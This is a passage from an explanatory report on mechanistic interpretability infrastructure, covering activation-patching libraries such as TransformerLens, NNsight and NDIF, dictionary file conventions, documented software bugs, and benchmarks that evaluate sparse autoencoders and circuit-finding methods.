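Interpretability researchers can test a dictionary by replacing an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction while a model runs, then measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream did more damage than replacing the output of attention or an MLP, probably because later layers depend on the residual stream for everything that came before. Neuroscientists cannot test a spike sorter by replacing the activity of a mouse's visual cortex with the sorter's output and checking whether the mouse can still see. The closest they come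 is activating chosen neurons with light, as Shin and colleagues did in their study of illusory contours.

The most practical difference is that the raw recordings are hardest to replace in the Allen Institute's data, while the trained dictionaries are hardest to replace in Gemma Scope. If the Allen Institute's raw voltages were lost, no one could recover them, because the recordings can't be repeated with the same mice. Sorting the voltages again would cost only a few thousand dollars. Anyone can generate new activations from a language model, but training the dictionaries takes a great deal of computing. An outsider who found a fault in Gemma Scope could probably retrain a few of its dictionaries, but could not afford to redo the whole set. She also could not reproduce the originals exactly, because Google trained them on text like that used to train its own models and has not released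 that text.

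## Which software do interpretability researchers share, and do they have a common format?

Hooks are pieces of code that read or change a model's activations while it runs. Researchers have to read activations to apply a dictionary to new text, and change them to find out whether a feature affects the model's answer. Several groups share libraries that make hooks easier to write.

### Copying an activation from one sentence to another

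Most open-weight models run in PyTorch, a free programming framework. A researcher can attach her own function to any component of a PyTorch model, such as a layer. Each time the component finishes, the function receives its output. The function can save a copy without affecting the model, or it can return different numbers for the next component to use instead.

Suppose she wants to know where in a model the identity of a landmark influences the answer. She could proceed as follows:

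1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with a hook that saves the output of layer 10 at the last fragment of "Tower".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" without hooks, and note how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, with a hook that replaces the output of layer 10 at the last fragment of "Colosseum" with the saved activation.
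4. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the first two runs.

This experiment is an example of activation patching. Let d be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If d is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the replacement, then the share of the difference that the copied activation carried over is

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

A high share suggests that later layers get the landmark's identity from this activation, but it does not show which of the activation's thousands of numbers they use. Copying more activations is not always more informative. If the sentences had the same number of fragments and she copied layer 10's output at all of them, the later layers would repeat the first run and the model would answer "Paris".

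In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three numbers inside one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while it continued the words "The truth is the". This made the model produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The change took six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with their library, NNsight. A researcher who uses ordinary hooks also has to remember to remove them, because any hooks left in place will alter every later run.

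### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Model developers name and arrange components differently. The layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one model fails on the other.

The first two major versions of TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created, solved this by rewriting every supported model in one uniform structure, so the same analysis code worked on all of them. But somebody had to rewrite each new kind of model by hand, and the copy could differ from the original. Some differences come from rounding, since the order of operations can change the last digits of a result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. This rarely matters unless two possible next words have almost equal scores. A mistake in the rewriting could change the model's output more than rounding does.

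TransformerLens has abandoned this design. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs the original code from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). An adapter for each kind of model translates that model's component names into the library's own. At release, version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0. The developers test each adapter by comparing its output with that of the original model.

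Because of this change, two studies of the same model can get different results if they use different versions of TransformerLens. By default, version 2 altered a model's weights when loading it, which simplified some analyses and left the predictions essentially unchanged. For example, GPT-2's layers subtract the average from an activation before using it, so version 2 removed the average in advance. The activation (5, 1, 3) became (2, −2, 0). A dictionary feature that depends only on the first number and has a threshold of 3 would be active in the original and inactive in the altered version. Version 3 leaves the weights alone unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. Readers therefore need to know which version and settings a study used.

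NNsight and pyvene wrapped the original code from the start. With *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a researcher can describe interventions in a configuration and share the altered model with others. An intervention can be fixed, like the copied activation above, or have trainable parameters.

Wrapping preserves the model's exact behaviour and makes new models available sooner, but it leaves users with the original component names and exposes them to changes in Hugging Face's code. To address both problems, *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives components the same names in more than 50 models. Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shape and that interventions change the result. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that may miss subtle bugs.

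Speed is seldom a reason to choose one library over another. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 8.5 billion parameters, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NNsight, pyvene and an older library, baukit, took about the same time. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights. It also took almost three times as long to patch the smallest model, but not the other two. These tests predate version 3 of TransformerLens.

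### Running experiments on shared hardware

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that many researchers study weak models. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. More capable open-weight models were available, but the largest need several expensive graphics cards just to load.

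The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight on her own machine and adds `remote=True` to send it to NDIF. Several people can use the same copy of a model at once because one user's interventions do not permanently change it. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models.

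Sending an experiment over the network takes roughly the same time whatever the model's size, but larger models take longer to load. In the developers' tests, NDIF was faster than a researcher's own high-performance computer for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Petals, another system for using models remotely, was much slower at patching because it had to send activations back to the user for each change. Researchers cannot use NDIF's approach on proprietary models unless the companies that own them agree to offer similar access.

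NDIF and OpenScope both run outside researchers' experiments at a central facility. OpenScope's reviewers select a few proposals a year, while an NNsight user can run a new experiment on NDIF whenever it has capacity.

### Dictionaries and graphs

SAELens trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that others have released. It works most closely with TransformerLens but also accepts activations from other sources, including NNsight.

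The library circuit-tracer uses transcoders to show how features interact on a particular piece of text. It draws an attribution graph whose points represent active features, fragments of the input and possible next words. Error points represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict. Lines show how strongly one point directly affects another.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then combined Texas with "capital". When Lin suppressed the group of features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the group for Texas, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When he added a California feature, it answered "Sacramento". These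 results fit the proposed steps, which would otherwise have been only a hypothesis, but one example doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed circuit-tracer, and Decode Research built it into its website, Neuronpedia. Lin reports that in 2025 four teams using shared tools split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder, a task that would have burdened a single team.

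### Who maintains the libraries

These are the most recent public figures for each library. Stars are bookmarks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, so they measure interest rather than use.

| Library | Version | Maintainer | Indication of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 3.6.0 (August 2026) | Jonah Larson | Over 500 public projects depend on it (2025) |
| NNsight | 0.6.2 (April 2026) | NDIF team | 951 stars (June 2026) |
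| SAELens | 6.20.1 (October 2025), with later updates | Decode Research | 1,220 stars (February 2026) |
| circuit-tracer | 0.5.0 (April 2026) | Decode Research | Almost 5,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia (undated) |
| nnterp | – | NDIF team | 79 stars (January 2026) |

The TransformerLens version comes from NeuronScope, a tool that depends on it. The star count for NNsight comes from Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, and the one for SAELens comes from SourcePulse's *SAELens*. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* is the source for the graphs. NDIF runs a program that searches for papers citing or using its tools, according to its GitHub page.

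TransformerLens has had little money for a library that so many projects depend on. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then its maintainer, asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to work for two months on what became version 3. He asked for another $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring, and estimated that a total of $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. NWB's main grant provided more than 30 times that much each year. Nanda funded the first two months, and Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of 2025. He then stepped back, and Larson, a software engineer, took over in February 2026. Larson did not mention funding in the announcement of version 3.0.

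NDIF is much better funded. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes a $9 million US National Science Foundation award that also pays for shared computing and training. The foundation had committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025, and the award runs until April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*.

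The libraries also depend on one another. By default, circuit-tracer uses TransformerLens's old way of loading models, which Larson intends to remove in the next major version. The main tests for that code are switched off because of a fault in the testing system, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that changes to it "land essentially untested" at that level. Circuit-tracer can also use NNsight instead, but PyPI's *circuit-tracer* describes that option as experimental and slower.

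Version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer on PyPI, the standard site for installing Python software, came from a copy of the code in another person's account, not from Decode Research's repository. The two may be identical, but a reader could not tell from the version number alone which one a study had used.

### Does anything do the work of NWB?

Interpretability research has no single data standard like NWB for neural recordings. Researchers share some conventions for names, file formats and displays, but most of these are specific to a particular library.

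Even the activation that enters a model's first layer has several names:

| Library | Name in GPT-2 | Name in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | The same |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.0.hook_in` (the old name still works) | The same |
| NNsight | `transformer.h[0].input` | `model.layers[0].input` |
| nnterp | `layers_input[0]` | The same |

TransformerLens and nnterp each use a uniform naming scheme, but the two schemes differ. Circuit-tracer therefore includes a table that translates TransformerLens names into NNsight names, and someone has to add an entry for each new kind of model.

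Dictionary files vary in format too. SAELens contains separate conversion code for different releases, according to the copy of its changelog kept by Safety, a company that monitors Python packages. DANDI avoids this work by using NWB as its core format. Circuit-tracer needs transcoders in its own format for some functions. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the list of changes to circuit-tracer, the developers had been uploading converted copies of public transcoders, including all of those in Gemma Scope 2. They considered this a waste of time and storage, so in January 2026 they added a way for users to convert the files on their own machines.

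Neuronpedia provides the most widely shared display. Its graph viewer works with circuit-tracer, and the site also offers graphs from a tool by the OpenMOSS team. But a graph is hard to read without information about what activates each feature. When circuit-tracer first supported Gemma Scope 2, users could view graphs only for the smallest Gemma 3 model and some versions of the next smallest, because the files with that information were missing for the rest.

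For a time, NNsight also had something close to a common format for experiments. Its 2024 version turned an experiment into a graph of operations that users could save as a text file and send to another computer. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the current version instead runs the researcher's code in a separate thread, which waits until the model has computed each activation the code uses. A colleague would now normally need the Python code and the right version of the library to repeat the experiment.

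Interpretability researchers may need less from a data standard than neuroscientists do, because they can usually recompute an activation if they know the model, the text, the location in the model and the software settings.

### What a user needs to know about a dictionary

A dictionary's weights are of little use without some facts about how its developers trained it.

| Fact | What can go wrong without it |
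|---|---|
| Exact model | The user may apply a base model's dictionary to the chat version, where it may fit less well |
| Layer and site | Every layer's residual stream has the same length, so a program will accept the wrong one without an error |
| Changes to the model's weights | The activations may differ from those in training, as in the TransformerLens example |
| Scaling of activations | Features may switch on or off wrongly |
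| Special markers at the start of the text | The first activations may be of a kind the dictionary never saw in training |
| Rule for choosing active features | A Top-k dictionary will give different features if the program applies a threshold |
| Training text | The user cannot tell whether a missing feature was absent from the model or only from the text |

Suppose a dictionary's developers halved all activations before training, and each of its two features is active only above a strength of 1.5. An activation that should produce strengths of 3 and 1 has one active feature. If the user forgets to halve it, the strengths are 6 and 2, and both features are active. According to Safety, SAELens has reduced the risk of this error by building the scaling factor into the finished dictionary's weights and recording it.

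Users can sometimes work out a missing fact. For example, they could look for the layer a dictionary was trained on by trying it on every layer and seeing where it reconstructs activations best. This test would not identify the training text, and it might not distinguish two similar versions of a model.

Nobody appears to have surveyed how often developers record these facts. The model and layer are usually part of a dictionary's name or location, so they are probably the most reliably recorded. Developers record training details less consistently. For example, Qwen-Scope and one of the Pythia releases omit the amount of training text.

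### Errors that reached users

The most far-reaching publicly documented error came from a change to Hugging Face's transformers library, which contains the code for most open-weight models. Before version 4.54, a layer in Llama or Qwen returned a container whose first item was the activations for all the texts in a batch. From that version on, the layer returned the activations directly, so existing code that took the first item got the activations for only the first text. A researcher who tried to set a layer's output to zero for a batch of eight sentences could change it for only the first sentence, with no error message.

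Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he does not list them. He adds that nnterp's automatic checks detected the change on the first day. The library now returns activations in the same form whichever version of the code a model uses.

Decode Research documented a bug in how circuit-tracer calculated a transcoder's error, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't explain. Some transcoders have a direct path from input to output as well as their features, and circuit-tracer left this path out. If an MLP's true output was 10, the features contributed 6 and the direct path contributed 3, circuit-tracer calculated an error of 4 instead of 1. Its graphs therefore made these transcoders look worse than they were and exaggerated the influence of the error. The bug affected Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 graphs made with such transcoders,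 and the developers fixed it on 14 January 2026.

The same release fixed a bug with Gemma 3 chat models. Their prompts begin with four fixed fragments on which the transcoders had not been trained, so circuit-tracer should have ignored the errors at all four, but it ignored only the first. A later version also rejects prompts that don't begin with the expected markers, which alerts users to a mistake they might otherwise miss.

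The recorded faults in SAELens mostly concern settings. Decode Research's *Releases* (2025) describes two that were corrected in October 2025. Example notebooks read the setting that adds a start-of-text marker from the wrong place, and the same evaluation had different defaults when run from Python and from the command line. In an earlier version, two ways of loading a dictionary could return different settings, according to Safety's *Sae-lens*.

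Few reports of software errors describe their effects on research. None of these release notes identifies a paper whose conclusions changed, and the circuit-tracer notes do not list the affected graphs. Anyone with the prompt, the model and the transcoders can easily correct a graph by generating it again, but its owner has to know which version of the program produced it to tell whether it is affected.

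Comparing libraries will not catch every error. Six days before they fixed the direct-path fault, circuit-tracer's developers added tests to check that the program gave identical results with TransformerLens and NNsight. The fault affected graphs made with either library, so the results could match and both be wrong, as can happen with two spike sorters that share a method.

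## How can anyone tell whether a dictionary is right?

Researchers can check a spike sorter against a neuron's known spikes, but they have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Such a list may not exist, because there could be many equally good ways to divide the information in an activation into features.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. Some make artificial activations from features they chose, or train a small model to work in a known way. Others use ordinary models and test whether a dictionary helps with a task, such as detecting a concept in text or changing what the model writes.

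### Artificial activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They trained four types of dictionary on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

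They measured reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. To see whether a dictionary had found the true features, researchers compared each true direction with the nearest one in the dictionary using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

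When all the features were equally common, three of the four types had an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, Top-k, recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but Top-k recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, especially rare ones.

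These artificial features occurred independently of one another, whereas features of real text often occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes such relationships. Its main version has 16,384 features, most of them arranged in trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Dictionaries trained on it showed the same gap between reconstruction and feature quality.

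Matching Pursuit dictionaries match and subtract features one at a time, as Kilosort does with its templates. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that these dictionaries improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

### Eight measures for real models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures for dictionaries trained on real language models:

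| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a known concept, such as a profession |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some features can alter one fact about a city but leave others alone |
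| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature stays inactive on examples it should cover |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but preserves other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from using a misleading clue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category leaves the detection of others intact |

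The score for loss recovered is

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H is the model's error at predicting the next word. H_orig is the error with the original activation, H* with the reconstruction, and H₀ with the activation set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They found that dictionaries that balanced reconstruction and sparsity better did not reliably do better on the other measures.

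The clearest example was the Matryoshka type, named after Russian nesting dolls. During training, a small part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger part that contains the first, and so on. This helps the dictionary keep general features as well as specific ones. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries scored best on five of the eight measures when between 40 and 200 features were active, even though they reconstructed activations less accurately than Top-k dictionaries.

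Larger dictionaries usually had more accurate reconstructions and more interpretable features, but most types did worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. The Matryoshka type's advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for these tests to work.

### When a general feature has gaps

Feature absorption, which David Chanin and others described in 2024, is a side effect of training a dictionary to use few active features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", which adds 2λ to the training loss. If the "lion" feature also includes the "starts with L" direction, it can reconstruct the activation alone, which adds only λ.

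The general feature then means something like "starts with L, except for lion". Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95% of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who browsed the feature's strongest examples would have no reason to suspect the gaps. If she suppressed the feature to stop the model from using first letters, it would not work on the words the feature misses.

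Matryoshka training reduces this problem. In the other six types, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew, but in the Matryoshka type it increased only slightly. Allowing more active features also helps, although a longer list of them is harder for a person to read.

### Are the measures themselves reliable?

Chanin, who helped develop SAEBench, later tested six of its measures of overall quality, including a newer version of sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

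He first scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have had to differ by 0.083 for anyone to tell them apart reliably from one run each. He then scored dictionaries at many points during training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

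For the third test, Chanin used the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, for which he could construct a perfect dictionary. On SCR with 10 features removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Two of the Matryoshka type's five wins are on SCR and TPP. The other three are on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, and Chanin did not test absorption. The case for Matryoshka dictionaries is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, but it still has some support.

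The most reliable measure in the audit was the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it separated similar dictionaries poorly. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka type from three random seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A developer who tries several small changes and keeps the one with the best SAEBench result may just be choosing a seed that happened to score well.

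Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a partly random dictionary would score by training dictionaries whose directions had to stay near random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, one of these had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 after normal training. Another scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. On RAVEL, such dictionaries did as well as normal ones or better.

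These results are a little less damning than they sound, because the dictionaries could still learn a great deal. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations are almost always close to perpendicular, so a 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity to a useful one from about 0 to 0.6.

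When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and RAVEL scores fell from more than 0.7 to around 0.6. Training the directions therefore improves a dictionary. But one dictionary with fixed directions still scored 0.70 on single-feature probing, the same as its fully trained counterpart. Its encoder had learned when to activate each feature, and among more than 70,000 features, some will probably match any given concept fairly well by chance.

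*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that feature descriptions can also score well when the model's weights are random. High interpretability scores are therefore only a minimum requirement for a dictionary.

### The same training with a different seed

If a model had one true set of features and training could find it, two dictionaries trained the same way should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights.

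Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

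Many of the unshared features were not obviously noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a test of how well the description predicted the feature's activity. The most similar feature in the other dictionary was unrelated to law. A researcher who downloads a single dictionary will miss some interpretable features that a dictionary trained with another seed would contain.

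Agreement between dictionaries depends on how developers train them. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Older types that penalise total feature strength agreed more than Top-k dictionaries. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of these older types, found that over 90% of features were shared.

Users of Gemma Scope can't easily check this. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every dictionary in the set from the same seed. If two Gemma Scope dictionaries for neighbouring layers have similar features, some of the similarity may come from the shared seed.

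Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave a more reassuring account of the same problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained dictionary. The stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

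The unstable features also tended to occupy the same regions of the activation space in different dictionaries, even when the individual directions differed. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can together describe every point on a flat surface, and so can (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but each direction in the second pair has a similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart in the first. In more dimensions, the similarity can be much lower. Two dictionaries may therefore locate some information in the same part of an activation but divide that part into different directions.

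Gerasimov and colleagues used this to build more stable dictionaries by pooling distinct features from several seeds, without losing explained variance. This helps a researcher who needs a broad description of a model more than someone looking for a rare feature, because rare features are the most likely to depend on the seed.

Features also may not be basic units. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Patrick Leask and others, who trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of a first and found that it could split them into more specific ones. Two dictionaries can therefore contain different features without either being wrong, if they only divide the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose recommend judging a dictionary by whether its divisions are useful.

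### Finding a variable inside a model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares dictionaries with other kinds of method. Its four tasks are working out who received an object in a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. Researchers submit their methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on unseen examples.

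In one half of the benchmark, a method has to find the circuit for a task, meaning the parts of the model and the connections between them that produce the answer. Four of the five models are ordinary, but Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth to do a task through a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether a method found the right connections. The best method scored 0.81 on this model, where 1 is perfect, and randomly chosen circuits scored 0.44.

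Activation patching of one connection at a time, the most direct method, scored only 0.28, but it outperformed every other method on one of the GPT-2 tests. A good result on an ordinary model therefore doesn't guarantee that a method can find a known circuit. To explain the low score, Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given the method too few examples, because it is slow to run, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

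In the other half, a method has to find where a model stores a particular piece of information. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. A researcher chooses the features she thinks represent the carry, and replaces their values with the ones they take when the model adds 30 and 47, which needs no carry. If she is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The table shows the percentage of such replacements that had the predicted effect in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. The first two columns concern the position of the correct answer in a list of choices. The last three come from RAVEL, which Mueller and colleagues added to this half of the benchmark.

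| What the researcher replaced | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for this variable | 77 | 76 | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Selected numbers from the activation | 63 | 63 | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected dictionary features | 51 | 54 | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 43 | 48 | 49 | 45 |

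The method in the first row has an advantage because it learns new directions from examples of each variable. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer because, in both, the same procedure selected which numbers or features to replace. The dictionary features, which came from Gemma Scope, did no better than the raw numbers that researchers train dictionaries to replace.

Every method did poorly at finding the carry. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a form that none of the methods can find. A low score on an ordinary model can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the researchers guessed wrong about how the model works.

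### Steering, detection and simpler alternatives

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries are useful for two practical tasks. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 chat models. A language model then wrote passages about each concept. In the detection task, a method had to tell these passages from others. In the steering task, it had to make the chat model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

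Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the mean 0, as when an answer keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

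One of the simple methods, difference in means, needs no dictionary. It averages the activations for passages that contain the concept, subtracts the average for passages that don't, and uses the result as a direction:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

These are average scores over the four layers. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
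| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the dictionaries' poor result on detection seems to come from their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The features could detect most concepts, but the descriptions often led to the wrong features. Even so, a program that simply counted words did almost as well as the better-chosen features. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so the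 test may not have shown what dictionaries do best.

Choosing features this way did not help with steering. A feature that is active whenever a concept appears may have little influence on whether the model writes about that concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the steering result. They selected and labelled features with their own supervised method, and report that dictionaries then came close to the reference score for LoRA. This suggests that the original test underestimated dictionaries because it used features poorly suited to steering. A score near LoRA's would still leave dictionaries well behind a written instruction in the original tests. Needing supervision also removes part of their appeal, which was that they find concepts without being told what to look for.

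Dictionaries have done better in some other uses. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result from Adam Karvonen and others, who used dictionary features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. This method gave the best available balance between preventing the expressions and preserving the model's other abilities. A few features could cover this narrow task, whereas AxBench covers hundreds of concepts.

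The evidence on probing is also mostly negative. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect, for instance, whether a statement is true. Chanin reports that Subhash Kantamneni and others found in 2025 that probes based on dictionary features did worse than ordinary probes when training examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. One might have expected a short list of meaningful features to help in those conditions.

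Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 after testing probes on a safety-related task, and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Several members of that team had built Gemma Scope, and two of them also took part in Kantamneni's study. They had good reason to hope that dictionaries would work, which makes their negative results more convincing.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe limited to a few dictionary features was more accurate than one limited to the same number of raw entries from the activation, which scored 0.65. This doesn't contradict Kantamneni's result, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activation. The information is more concentrated in a dictionary, so a person can more easily see what the probe relies on, but a probe that can use the whole activation is usually more accurate.

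All these tests begin with a concept that somebody has already named. A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody had thought of, unlike difference in means, ordinary probes and written instructions, which need a named concept to start from. The Qwen team used a dictionary this way when it ranked features by activity to find out why a model had switched to Chinese. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure what researchers learn by exploring features by hand. To test discovery fairly, researchers might plant an unexpected behaviour in a model and compare how quickly people find it with and without a dictionary.

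### Have the tests led to better methods?

A benchmark should help a field build on earlier work by showing which methods are effective, so that other groups can adopt them. Among dictionary methods, the best candidate for an example is Matryoshka training. Google DeepMind used it for Gemma Scope 2, released nine months after SAEBench, and anyone who uses those dictionaries now benefits from it. But the method was older than SAEBench and had already done well in its inventors' own tests. Three of the people who worked on Gemma Scope 2 had also worked on SAEBench, so this is only partly a case of one group adopting what another had shown to work.

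The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a clearer record of outsiders improving on its starting methods. Its organisers ran an open competition on it, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results from November 2025, seven months after the benchmark appeared. Entrants did well at finding circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out parts of the model whose contribution was unstable. They made substantial gains at finding variables by using methods that could transform the activation space nonlinearly instead of only choosing linear directions in it. There is little evidence yet that researchers outside the competition have adopted these methods.

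Researchers have built on one another's tests more readily than on one another's dictionaries. The newer sparse-probing measure in SAEBench is based on Kantamneni's study of probing, and it was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. That audit also relied on SynthSAEBench, then only three months old, and on a public Gemma Scope dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and RAVEL tests from SAEBench, and they offer their partly random dictionaries as a standard comparison for new designs.

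Spike-sorting developers can combine the best-performing version of each step into a new sorter, as SpikeInterface's developers did with Lupin. Dictionary developers could try the same, but would first need measures that detect small improvements. Until then, a new type of dictionary can score highest on a benchmark without being any better, and a real improvement can go unnoticed.

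## Does shared infrastructure produce understanding, or only more analysis?

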